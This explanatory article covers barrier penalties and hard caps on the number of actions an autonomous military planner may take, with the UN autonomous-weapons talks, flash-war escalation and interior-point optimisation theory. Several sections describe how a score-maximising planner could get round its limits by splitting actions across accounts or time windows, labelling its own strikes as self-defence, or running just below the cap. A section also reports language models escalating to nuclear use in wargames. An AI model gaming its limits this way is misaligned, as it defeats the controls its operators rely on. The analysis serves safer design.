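# Barrier penalties and hard limits for autonomous military planners

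## The problem: limiting what an autonomous planner may do at machine speed

An autonomous military planner is software that chooses a course of military action by searching for the orders that score highest on an objective. Its designers write the objective, which might award a point for each enemy radar put out of action. Barrier penalties and hard limits are two ways to restrict how much such a planner may do. A hard limit is a number of actions that the planner must never exceed. A barrier penalty is a term in the objective that subtracts an amount from the score, and this amount grows without bound as the number of actions nears the limit, so searching for a high score leads the planner away from the limit. Both ideas come from civilian fields, mainly optimisation and control engineering.

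The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* traces military planning software to the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the US military developed in the late 1980s to optimise the transport of people and supplies. Current systems also help plan strikes. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, Israeli programs such as Habsora and Lavender propose targets and recommend munitions and strike schedules, and analysts who once produced about 50 targets a year reportedly came to produce as many as 100 a day. The same article reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, said humans will always make the final decision to shoot.

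Some weapons already attack without a human choosing the specific target. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) describes a Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. Its operators programmed it to fly towards the area, but the onboard AI reportedly selected the object to hit. A planner, in the sense used here, would go further than picking one target and issue many orders in succession without waiting for approval. Klare (2023) notes in *Assessing the Dangers* that designers of autonomous weapons already write software limits on where a weapon may operate, which types of target it may engage, and under what circumstances. A cap on the number of actions would be a further limit.

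### Flash wars and the case for limits that act on their own

An autonomous planner can propose actions faster than people can review them, which undermines the obvious safeguard of having a person approve each one. In the Gaza war, according to an essay on The Forge, an Australian defence site, Lavender generated more than 37,000 potential targets in its first days, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each. At that pace, a single reviewer would need over 200 hours to clear the list. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that having a human watch and intervene when needed works no better, because short decision windows and people's tendency to trust machines turn supervision into rubber-stamping.

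Another fear is that two automated forces could provoke each other into escalating. Writers call this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, a large sale of stock-index futures that day led high-frequency trading programs to pass the falling contracts rapidly back and forth. This deepened the fall, and the Dow Jones index lost more than 9% within minutes. Human investors who sold in alarm made it worse. Each sale was reasonable for the seller. The essay argues that escalation may likewise be the best immediate move for a battlefield system that maximises the chance of winning, even where the exchange that follows leaves both sides worse off.

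As an invented example of the loop, suppose each side's planner answers every hostile action with 1.5 of its own. One stray shot then draws 1.5 actions in reply, those draw 2.25, and the twelfth reply consists of about 130 actions. If each reply takes ten seconds, the exchange reaches that size in two minutes. If each side instead answered each hostile action with only half an action on average, the exchange would die out by itself. The exchange grows when the ratio of reply to provocation is above one, and neither side can know the other's ratio in advance.

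Physical distance slows some of this down, because missiles and aircraft take time to arrive however fast the software that launched them is. The concern is therefore greatest where nothing has to travel. In an interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, singled out cyberwarfare, which he said already moves at machine speed. He thinks a ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely and that "circuit breakers" are vital.

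That term also comes from the stock market. After the crash of 1987, the New York Stock Exchange adopted rules that halt all trading when the main indices move too fast, and after 2010 regulators added halts for single stocks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a circuit breaker as a mechanism that is set up beforehand, acts automatically and resets quickly, like the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a battlefield version. States would agree on an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fronts and the variety of weapons in use. When the metric rose too quickly, every autonomous system would pause or scale back its offensive actions but continue surveillance so that commanders could see what was happening.

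Nobody has fielded this proposal, and the essay acknowledges several obstacles. An exchange can halt trading because all trades pass through it, but a war has no such central switch. A treaty could require each state to install its own, but global rules on military AI have stalled, as Yang (2026) reported in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*. States would also have to agree on how to measure the metric, and an aggressor could pursue its aims while staying just below the trigger.

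A cap on one's own planner avoids the first obstacle because it needs no central switch. In the numerical example, a cap on either side breaks the loop, because the other side soon has nothing new to respond to. However, the capped side may stop shooting while it is still under attack. A cap also leaves the last obstacle in place, since a planner can work just below any limit with a sharp edge. Much of the case for barrier penalties depends on the hope that they would prevent this.

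### Do automated platforms escalate conflicts?

The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have asked different questions. The best-known experiment suggests that leaders show more restraint when they lose a drone than when they lose a crewed aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) put national security professionals through a crisis in which an adversary shoots down a US aircraft, and randomly varied whether the aircraft had a crew. According to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave, every team proposed retaliatory strikes when the aircraft had a crew, and none did when it was a drone. He argues that losing a drone gives leaders less reason to weaken the attacker and provokes less anger.

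The essay on The Forge uses real incidents to argue the opposite. Its central claim is that uncrewed aircraft create a moral hazard, in which leaders take bigger risks when their own side's lives are not at stake. In 2018 an armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it came from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defences near Damascus.

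Iran's shootdown of a US Global Hawk surveillance drone in 2019 supports both sides of this debate. President Trump ordered a strike in response and cancelled it shortly before execution. Lin-Greenberg quotes him as saying that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference", which supports the view that drones dampen retaliation. The Forge's interpretation is that Iran fired in the first place because the aircraft had no crew. These readings are compatible, since drones may make the first incident more likely and the response milder. The net effect would then depend on how many incidents there are.

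None of this bears directly on flash wars, because in all these cases people made the decisions over hours or days, and the aircraft in Lin-Greenberg's experiment were remotely piloted. A wargame by RAND, the US research organisation, is more relevant. The speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in that wargame, but this is the result of a single game.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three commercial language models played opposing leaders through 21 nuclear crises, choosing each turn from a 30-step ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games, depending on the model, and none ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something. Their behavior varied greatly with circumstances. On a scale where 1,000 is strategic nuclear war, the median peak for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 175 in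 open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the effect of deadlines is hard to isolate because they were tied to particular scenarios. These were also general-purpose chat models playing a game, not fielded planners.

So the claim that automated planners would escalate remains unproven, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats the wider effect of AI on nuclear stability as uncertain too. A limit is still justified if there is a real chance that the reply ratio sometimes exceeds one, at a speed that leaves no time for a person to step in.

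### A planner with 100 actions an hour

In a hypothetical example, a planner directs a group of drones against air-defence radars. Its objective awards one point for each disabled radar, and each order to attack counts as one action. Its operators allow it at most 100 actions an hour.

The *hard limit*, L, also called the cap or ceiling, is 100 actions. The *gap*, g, is the number of actions left before the hard limit, so after 93 actions the gap is 7. The *stake*, θ, is the value of one more action to the planner, in the units of its objective. If one more sortie has a one-in-four chance of disabling a radar, the stake is 0.25 points.

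A *graded cost* is a penalty in the objective that rises with the count. It may be mild or steep, and it may stay finite at every count. A *barrier penalty* is a graded cost that tends to infinity as the gap tends to zero. One simple form is μ divided by the gap, where the constant μ is the *barrier weight*. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.02 points after 50 actions, 0.1 after 90 and 1 after 99, and it has no finite value at 100.

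The *backstop* is the mechanism that enforces the hard limit regardless of the planner's objective. In the example, it could be a small separate program on the radio link that counts orders and blocks the 101st. Subtler versions include the control barrier function, a rule that tightens as the system nears its limit.

Two kinds of behaviour can undermine a limit. *Bunching* is an excess of choices at or just below a threshold, caused by the threshold. Economists observe it in tax data. Suppose a planner would take 80, 115 and 170 actions in three different hours without a cap. A cap of 100 actions per hour would reduce the last two totals to 100, and over a month the log would show many hours at exactly 100. *Splitting* means dividing one large action into parts so that each part is counted or penalised less. If the operators count only attacks that use more than four drones, the planner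 can score better by sending three drones at a time, and the count stays at zero while the attacks continue.

### Three designs and two tests

The operators could rely on the cap alone, on a graded penalty alone, or on a *hybrid design*, which puts a graded penalty in the planner's objective and a separate backstop outside it. A good design should give the planner no advantage from operating at the limit and should let an outsider check that the limit holds.

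A planner that operates at its limit, even without crossing it, has little room for miscounts, delays or faults. Payne's simulation included random accidents that replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated its chosen action, which was at 725 in one case and 950 in the other. Operating at the limit is also a political problem, because a force that runs at its ceiling every hour looks to an adversary like one that treats the ceiling as a quota.

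The outsider in the other test might be an inspector, a rival state or the planner's own high command. None of them can rely on knowing what the software will do. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no method currently exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Trial runs are of limited help. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put each question to eight language models five times, and on questions of nuclear escalation all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. These were general-purpose models answering multiple-choice questions, but if a planner built on such a model varied as much, a clean test record would be weak evidence of what it would do next. The outsider must therefore be able to check the ceiling without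 predicting the planner's choices.

The cap alone is easy to inspect, since an inspector need only examine the program that counts and refuses orders. But with a stake of 0.25 points, it gives the planner no reason to take fewer than 100 actions, because the 100th is worth exactly as much as the first.

A graded penalty alone has the opposite problem. Suppose the penalty is the square of the number of actions divided by 2,500, or 4 points at 100 actions. Near 100, one more action adds only about 0.08 points to the penalty, less than the 0.25 at stake, so the planner stops only at about 312. There is no bunching at 100 because the penalty doesn't jump there. In theory, a barrier penalty would stop the planner sooner, but that guarantee depends on the planner computing its objective correctly and following it, and an outsider would have to verify both.

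The hybrid is meant to combine the backstop's checkable ceiling with the restraint of the graded penalty. With the simple barrier penalty above and a weight of 1, however, the planner in the example stops at 98 actions, which is hardly an improvement on 100. With a weight of 100, it stops at 80. If the stake rises, as it might with a deadline or an enemy attack, the planner moves back up towards the limit. Whether a hybrid passes the first test therefore depends on numbers that somebody has to choose before the fighting starts.

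None of the works named here describes a military system that puts a barrier penalty on the number of actions it takes. One may exist in secret or in literature these works do not cover. For now, the evidence for such a design comes from optimisation, control engineering, reinforcement learning and public economics, and a result that holds for a robot arm or a taxpayer may not hold for a planner at war.

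## Choosing what the limit counts and where it stands

To set a cap of 100 actions an hour, the operators have to decide what counts as an action, over what period to count actions, whose actions to include, and why the limit should be 100 rather than 50. A careless decision on any of these can let the planner score higher without breaking the rule.

### The unit

Expert proposals mostly restrict where, when and against what an autonomous weapon may operate. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sorts the available controls into three types. Some apply to the weapon itself, limiting its types of target, its area and duration of operation, and its effects, or providing a way to switch it off. Others apply to its surroundings, for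 example by keeping civilians out of the area. The rest let people supervise the weapon and intervene. According to the report, the underlying problem is that something in the environment triggers the weapon, so its user does not know in advance exactly what it will strike, when or where. This uncertainty grows when the weapon has more time and more room to move. The report's examples of limits on the weapon itself do not include a maximum number of engagements (attacks on a target).

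That idea does appear in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's group of governmental experts drafted elements for a possible agreement. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls on states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and "the number of engagements" a weapon can undertake autonomously. This is the closest official wording to a cap on actions.

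Delegations disputed the phrase at the group's final session, which ended on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed it among the elements that states should keep, but the chair then proposed wording without it. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the discussion. Norway accepted that the broader term "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but wanted the explicit words restored because a limit on engagements before "some kind of reauthorization" is a practical safeguard. Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted them restored. Israel asked the group to present all the limits as examples of practical tools, or else to delete or heavily qualify some of them.

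The group adopted its report by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128 and noted that the text was not yet public. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". The transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that the following week the chair summarised the agreed elements without mentioning the number of engagements, and Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions. These accounts do not establish whether the phrase survived.

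The candidate units differ in how well they suit a barrier penalty. A restriction on target types is either kept or broken. The ICRC (2026), for instance, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. A planner does not get gradually closer to breaking such a rule, so a penalty has no gap to act on and only a backstop can enforce the rule. Limits on area and duration do have a gap, measured in kilometres or minutes, but they do not limit intensity. A planner confined to one valley for one hour could still take full part in the two-minute escalation described earlier.

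A limit on intensity works better if it counts munitions rather than engagements or large attacks, because the number of munitions stays the same however the planner groups them. If the limit counts engagements, the planner can use more force in each one. For example, a cap of 100 engagements allows 400 munitions if the planner fires four at every radar where one would do. If only large attacks count, the planner splits them into small ones.

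But a plain count of munitions gives a small drone the same weight as a cruise missile, and it leaves out cyberattacks, which use no munitions. Operators could assign weights, say 1 for the drone and 10 for the missile. The planner would then favour whichever weapon achieves most per unit of weight, so a badly chosen weight would lead it to favour the wrong weapon. In the examples below, each order releases one munition of the same kind, so the number of orders equals the number of munitions.

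### Why a rising cost rewards splitting

Suppose the operators add a barrier penalty of −20·ln(1 − x/100), where x is the number of actions in the hour. The penalty for ninety actions is about 46 points. If the planner directs three groups of drones, and the operators count actions and apply the penalty separately for each group, thirty actions by one group add about 7 points. The total penalty for the same ninety actions, split evenly among the groups, is then about 21 points.

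The discount does not depend on the logarithm. It arises with any cost that is zero at zero and *convex*, which means that each further action costs at least as much as the one before. Call the cost C, the total number of actions X, and the parts x₁, x₂ and so on. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The line from the origin to the point (X, C(X)) has height (xᵢ/X)·C(X) at xᵢ, and so

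C(xᵢ) ≤ (xᵢ/X)·C(X).

Adding this up over all the parts gives

C(x₁) + C(x₂) + … ≤ C(X),

because the fractions xᵢ/X sum to one. The parts cost strictly less than the whole unless the cost is a straight line up to X. A straight line means a flat price per action, which makes splitting pointless but also gives up the steep rise near the limit.

Splitting the actions across more accounts lowers the total penalty further. Ninety actions incur a penalty of about 19 points on nine accounts and 18.1 on ninety. The total cannot fall below 18, or 0.2 points per action, which is roughly the penalty for the first action on a new account. In the radar example, one more action is worth 0.25 points to the planner. With a single account, it stops after 20 actions because the next one would add slightly more than that to the penalty. With ten accounts, it takes 20 actions on each and reaches 200, twice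 the intended ceiling, without coming near the limit on any account.

Dividing the actions into groups lowered the penalty because each group had its own allowance of 100. Operators can fix this by applying the penalty to the combined total, −20·log(1 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/100), so that the division has no effect. The total has to cover every way the planner could divide its work, including by type of weapon, by sector of the front and by passing tasks to allied forces. Alternatively, operators can divide the allowance and the barrier weight among the groups. If each of the three groups has a third of both, thirty actions in each group again produce a total penalty of 46 points.

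The inequality is a theorem, so it applies to military planners too. Whether a trained planner would discover and use the discount is an empirical question that none of the works named here tests on such a planner.

### Clock hours and rolling hours

The planner can also split its actions between time periods. If the cap applies to each clock hour, the planner can take 100 actions just before 11:00 and another 100 just after. The enemy then faces 200 attacks within a few minutes, even though the log shows that the planner complied in both hours. The graded penalty has the same weakness. Ninety actions in quick succession incur a penalty of about 46 points if they all fall within one clock hour, but only about 24 in total if 45 fall before 11:00 and 45 after.

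A rolling window removes the boundary between clock hours. The counter adds up the actions of the preceding 60 minutes and permits a new one only if the total is below 100. An equivalent rule that is easy to program stores the times of the last 100 actions and permits the next only when the oldest is at least an hour old. No 60-minute period can then contain more than 100 actions, whereas counting by clock hour allows up to 200.

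The graded penalty should use the same rolling count as the limit. If a planner then spreads its attacks over several hours to reduce the penalty, the attacks come more slowly, which is what the operators want.

A limit of 100 actions in any rolling hour still lets the planner take all 100 in one minute. Operators could prevent this by adding a limit over a shorter window, such as ten actions in any five minutes. They may also want a limit over a longer window, because 100 actions an hour adds up to 2,400 a day.

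Under Norway's suggestion, the count would in effect run until a person reauthorises the system, rather than for a fixed time. This ties the allowance to human judgement, provided that the person considers each reauthorisation carefully. If an officer approved each new batch as quickly as Lavender's reviewers reportedly approved each target, the count could reset every 20 seconds and the cap would restrain the system very little.

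### Who shares the count

A combined total prevents splitting, but it creates a race when several planners share it. Suppose three planners each direct one group of drones, and the operators penalize each planner by the amount its own actions add to the total penalty. The first 30 actions add about 7 points, the next 30 about 11, and the 30 after that about 28. Each planner therefore gains by acting early, even when waiting would reveal better targets. The incentive is stronger under a bare cap, because a planner that arrives after the hundredth action cannot act at all. Fishing fleets that share a seasonal quota have a similar incentive to fish before the others do.

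This is a bad property in a system meant to slow escalation. The simplest fix is to have one planner direct all three groups, since it would gain nothing by racing itself. That requires reliable communication, which an enemy will try to jam.

Where the groups need their own planners, operators can give each a fixed share of the allowance, for example 40, 30 and 30. This ends the race and keeps the ceiling in place even if the groups lose contact, because the shares cannot add up to more than 100. However, one group may run out while another leaves half its share unused. Commanders could move unused actions between groups, but the system must subtract them from one share before adding them to another. Otherwise a lost message could leave the same action available to two groups.

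### The number

No official text specifies a numerical limit. According to the United Nations transcript of the September session, the ICRC pointed out that the draft measures "don't prescribe specific thresholds", even for the size of the area or the length of an operation. It considered the measures a minimum that states must not dilute, but their details would vary from case to case.

A treaty will not settle the matter soon either. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The conference ended on 21 November. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots'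 pact* reported that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The US and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. The convention operates by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Anews also reported that 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October that called for negotiations, but the resolution could not override the consensus rule. Any state that wants a cap before 2028 will have to choose the number itself.

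One basis for choosing the limit is how many actions people can review. At 100 an hour, a single reviewer has an average of 36 seconds for each. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. One reviewer handling recommendations one at a time could then approve at most 720 an hour. The five-second figure comes largely from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars, who need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation and gain little after seven. Choosing whom to kill is presumably harder than taking back control of a car, so 720 an hour looks far too high.

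Staffing may become the limiting factor before time does. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads plus one safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people, so a force with fewer people would have reason to lower its cap.

Another basis for the cap is the amount of force that would do unacceptable harm or that an adversary would interpret as the start of a general offensive. Suppose commanders put that amount at 120 attacks an hour, and up to 15 orders can be on their way before the counter registers them. The cap should then be no higher than 105. A very low cap is also risky, because commanders who need to waive it every day will soon waive it without thinking.

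### Tempo and decoys

A limit may give an advantage to a faster enemy that has none. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that its proposed five-second delay will be a disadvantage if China or Russia fields systems that engage at machine speed. It replies that US air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot already leave their supervisors a few seconds to intervene, and that commanders could waive the delay when they had to.

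A cap on the number of actions is less vulnerable to this objection than a delay, because it slows operations only after the first 100 actions. Unfortunately, the allowance is most likely to run out in an intense battle, when a pause is most dangerous. A person could authorise another batch, which would limit the pause to the few minutes this takes. The cap is still a real military disadvantage against an enemy that presents more than 100 worthwhile targets an hour for hours on end. Operators who adopt it accept that disadvantage in return for a smaller risk of a runaway exchange.

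An enemy who knows the cap could also exhaust it by sending 100 cheap decoys, then attacking once the planner has reached its limit. Keeping the cap secret would help, but that conflicts with letting outsiders check it. Decoys also work against forces without a cap, since every force can run out of missiles, but a cap well below the number of missiles in stock would run out sooner.

The graded penalty offers a better defence. Under a bare cap, a planner that doesn't look ahead has no reason to save its actions, and it may shoot at doubtful targets until it runs out of them. Suppose instead that the logarithmic penalty above applies and that a real target is worth 2 points. An object with a 30% chance of being real then has an expected value of 0.6 points. The planner stops shooting at such objects after 67 actions but continues to shoot at targets it is sure of until it reaches 90, so the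 penalty effectively reserves 23 actions for those targets.

Good decoys defeat this, because a planner that gives each decoy a 90% chance of being real will use 89 actions on them before the penalty stops it. The example also assumes that the planner estimates these chances correctly, and it is arithmetic, not a test on a military system.

### Whether self-defence counts

Exempting self-defence would answer much of both objections, since a force that had used up its allowance could still protect itself. Some states already read the UN text as compatible with this. Another UN transcript records Turkey stating, in the hours before the experts adopted their report, that the text does not rule out autonomous self-protection within limits a person has authorised beforehand. Singapore had argued earlier that week that threats to an air-defence system can arrive within seconds, too fast for a person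 to intervene meaningfully.

The self-defence exemption could become unlimited, because in a flash war each side can describe each of its attacks as a response to the other's last one. If strikes on enemy launchers count as self-defence, the planner can classify most of its campaign as exempt, and the exchange escalates as if there were no cap.

An exemption that depends on the purpose of an action is therefore too loose. The chair of the UN group made a similar point about autonomous weapons, saying that the definition depends on what a system can do and not on what it was designed for. Americans for Responsible Innovation draws a more workable boundary for its five-second rule. It would exclude systems that intercept incoming munitions, such as Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles from rockets, but would keep the delay as the default for attacks on people, vehicles or aircraft. Shooting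 down a rocket in flight gives the enemy much less reason to respond than destroying the launcher and its crew.

Even this boundary depends on recognising a munition correctly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft after mistaking it for an incoming missile. Operators could log every exempt interception and give interceptions a separate, much higher cap, so that such a mistake could not repeat indefinitely. The backstop should decide which actions are exempt, because a planner that labels its own actions would score higher by labelling them all defensive.

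## Choosing the shape and weight of the penalty

A planner stops when one more action would add more to the penalty than the action is worth, so the slope of the penalty matters more than its total size. Two penalty curves that have the same value at 80 actions can lead to very different behaviour at 95 if only one keeps getting steeper. The designer has to choose the shape of the curve and then the weight that scales it.

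### Five shapes compared

The table compares five penalties for a planner with a limit of 100 actions and a stake of 1 point. The count is x, the gap g is 100 − x, and ln is the natural logarithm. The weights give every curve a slope of 1 at 80 actions. Each cell gives the penalty in points, followed by the slope in brackets.

| Penalty | Formula | Gap 50 | Gap 20 | Gap 5 | Gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
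| Linear charge | x | 50 (1) | 80 (1) | 95 (1) | 99 (1) |
| Quadratic charge | x²/160 | 15.6 (0.63) | 40 (1) | 56.4 (1.19) | 61.3 (1.24) |
| Log barrier | −20·ln(g/100) | 13.9 (0.4) | 32.2 (1) | 59.9 (4) | 92.1 (20) |
| Inverse barrier | 400/g − 4 | 4 (0.16) | 16 (1) | 76 (16) | 396 (400) |
| Log barrier, straight line below gap 5 | −20·ln(g/100), then 59.9 + 4·(5 − g) | 13.9 (0.4) | 32.2 (1) | 59.9 (4) | 75.9 (4) |

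Textbooks usually write the log barrier as −μ·log(g) and the inverse barrier as μ/g. The versions in the table add a constant so that the penalty starts at zero, which leaves the slopes unchanged. The barrier weight μ is 20 for the log barrier and 400 for the inverse barrier.

The linear penalty gives the planner no reason to stop at any particular count. The planner takes as many actions as it can if each is worth 1.01 points, and none if each is worth 0.99. The quadratic penalty does produce a stopping point, but that point can be beyond the limit, as in the radar example. A planner with a stake of 1.5 points would stop at 120.

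The main difference between the two barriers is that the log barrier takes effect earlier. Its slope is μ/g, while the inverse barrier's is μ/g². After 50 actions, the log barrier removes 40% of the value of each further action, and the inverse barrier removes 16%. For targets worth 0.25 points, the planner stops after 20 actions under the log barrier and after 60 under the inverse barrier. The log barrier suits operators who want to save munitions for valuable targets from the start, while the inverse barrier suits those who don't mind how the planner uses the first half of its allowance but want a strong penalty near the end.

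Very close to the limit, the next action adds more to the penalty than the slope indicates. At a gap of 1, the slope of the log barrier is 20, but one more action would reduce the gap to zero, where the penalty is infinite.

### Penalties that start before the limit

Many penalties in machine learning stay at zero until the system breaks a limit. A common choice is the square of the excess, which for the planner would be w·(x − 100)² above 100 actions and zero below. With a stake of 1 point and a weight w of 0.1, the planner settles at 105 actions. A larger weight moves it closer to 100 but never below, so at best this penalty produces bunching.

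Penalties of this kind have a further weakness when there are several limits, as Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) explain in *Constrained Deep Networks*. Suppose a planner has exceeded its cap in the northern sector and is just under its cap in the southern one. The penalty pushes it to move actions south, and nothing pushes back until it has exceeded the southern cap too. It may then move actions north again. A barrier penalty in the south would push back before the planner reached that cap.

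To test this, Kervadec and colleagues trained neural networks to outline the prostate in medical scans, using limits on the outline in place of full labels. They scored each outline by its overlap with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. With several competing limits, a version of the log barrier scored 0.81, while the squared penalty and two methods that adjust the weight on a violation during training all scored zero. With a single limit on the outline's size, the barrier scored only slightly higher than the better of those two methods, 0.82 compared with 0.79. A planner with one cap might therefore gain less from an early penalty than a planner with many, although outlining an organ is a very different task from planning attacks.

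### How optimisers use the log barrier

The log barrier's main use is in interior-point methods, a family of algorithms that find the best solution to a problem with limits by searching strictly inside those limits. *Interior-point methods*, a textbook chapter by Stephen Boyd and Lieven Vandenberghe, describes a version that works in stages. The algorithm replaces each limit with a log barrier and finds the best point, then reduces the barrier's weight and searches again from that point. The chapter writes the weight as 1/t, so t grows as the weight shrinks.

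As the weight falls, the best point moves along a curve called the *central path*, which leads to the solution of the original problem. The chapter compares the best point to a particle at rest between two forces. One pulls it towards a better value of the objective, and the other pushes it away from each limit with a strength inversely proportional to the distance. For a planner whose actions all have the same value, the forces are θ and μ/g, which balance when the gap g equals μ/θ.

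A planner that stops at a point on the central path scores at most m/t, or mμ, below the best permitted plan, where m is the number of limits. The proof requires a convex problem, which roughly means that each further action adds no more to the score than the one before, and that any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted.

Let f(x) be the score of a plan x, let g₁(x), …, gₘ(x) be its gaps to the m limits, and let x* be the best plan under the barrier. Now replace each barrier with a fixed reward of λᵢ = μ/gᵢ(x*) for every unit of gap that the plan leaves. At x* this reward has the same slope as the barrier had, so x* is still the best plan. Any other permitted plan x has gaps of zero or more, and therefore

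f(x) ≤ f(x) + λ₁g₁(x) + … + λₘgₘ(x) ≤ f(x*) + λ₁g₁(x*) + … + λₘgₘ(x*) = f(x*) + mμ.

The last step holds because each λᵢgᵢ(x*) equals μ. No permitted plan can beat x* by more than mμ points.

In the example, a weight of 20 stops the planner at 80 actions, so it loses exactly 20 of the 100 points it could have scored. If the operators also set a five-minute cap and a daily cap, each with its own barrier of weight 20, the three penalties together would lower the score by at most 60 points. Commanders could use this figure to decide whether the restraint is worth the lost points. However, real planning problems are rarely convex, because munitions cannot be divided and the targets' values depend on each other, so the guaranteed maximum may not hold.

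### Newton steps and self-concordance

Interior-point methods usually use Newton's method to find the best point for each weight. At the current point, the algorithm fits a parabola with the same slope and curvature as the objective, then moves to the top of the parabola. With a log barrier of weight μ and a stake of θ, each step changes the gap from g to g·(2 − θg/μ). With a weight of 20 and a stake of 1, a search that starts at 70 actions moves to 85, then 81.25, then 80.08, and after four steps it is within 0.001 of the best point, 80.

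A parabola is a good guide only if the curvature changes slowly. This is a concern near a barrier, where the curve bends more and more sharply. In the late 1980s, Yurii Nesterov and Arkadi Nemirovski identified a condition that makes the problem manageable. A convex function h of one variable is *self-concordant* if its derivatives satisfy

|h‴| ≤ 2·(h″)^(3/2)

at every point. The condition limits how fast the curvature can change relative to the curvature itself. For −ln(g), the second derivative is 1/g² and the third is 2/g³, so the two sides are exactly equal. The inverse barrier 1/g fails the test at every gap above about 0.9.

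Self-concordance lets us bound the number of Newton steps, however small the weight becomes. Boyd and Vandenberghe's lecture slides, *Convex Optimization*, show that if the algorithm reduces the weight slowly enough, the number of steps needed to reduce the error by a given factor grows no faster than the square root of the number of limits. In practice it grows even more slowly. *Interior-point methods* reports tests on 2,000 random problems in which the average rose only from about 21 steps to 27 as the problems became a hundred times larger.

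This is an argument for using the log barrier in a military planner. The plan's distance from the limit depends on the planner finding the best point, and a search that stops early could end somewhere else. But the theory covers only planners that solve a suitable convex problem by Newton's method, and a planner built on a neural network may not work that way.

### From Dikin to Karmarkar

Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick developed barrier methods in the 1960s. In the Soviet Union, I. I. Dikin published a related method in 1967 for linear programming, where the objective and limits are all linear. In 1974 he proved that it converges to the solution. American researchers proposed the same method in the 1980s, and Dikin's earlier publication became known only later.

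By then barrier methods had gone out of fashion. Newer methods that seemed more efficient had displaced them in the 1970s "nearly to the point of oblivion", according to Wright (2005) in *The interior-point revolution in optimization*. Researchers also worried that very small weights would make the Newton equations numerically unreliable, but this problem is milder than they thought, according to *Interior-point methods*.

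Interest revived in 1984, when Narendra Karmarkar announced a fast interior method for linear programming. Two years later, Philip Gill and colleagues showed that it was closely related to the log barrier. In a 1994 book, Nesterov and Nemirovski extended the theory from linear to convex problems. More recently, *Interior point methods are not worse than simplex* (2025) relates the number of steps in a new algorithm to the number of straight segments needed to follow the central path.

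### Why the weight must stay fixed

The same formula serves opposite purposes in optimisation and in planner design. In optimisation, the goal is to find the best permitted solution, which in the example is 100 actions. With a stake of 1 point, a weight of 20 gives 80 actions, a weight of 2 gives 98, and a weight of 0.2 gives 99.8. The optimiser keeps reducing the weight, typically by a factor of 10 or 20 at each stage, until the remaining error is too small to matter. *Interior-point methods* says that the central path "has no significance beyond the fact that it leads to a solution".

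A designer who wants the planner to keep its distance from the cap must stop partway along that path and hold the weight at 20. The planner then stays 20 actions below the cap and gives up 20 points, a loss that would count as error in optimisation. If the weight falls to 0.2, the planner takes 99 actions, since it cannot take a fraction of one, and the log looks almost the same as it would under a bare cap.

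This matters because designers often reuse existing code, and code written for optimisation may reduce the weight automatically. Kervadec and colleagues multiply t by a fixed factor as training proceeds, which shrinks the weight each time. *Bounding boxes for weakly supervised segmentation* (2020), which applies the same penalty to another image task, also raises t during training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep t constant in the reinforcement-learning method they describe in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*. A constant t is the better choice for a designer who wants the planner to keep its distance from the limit.

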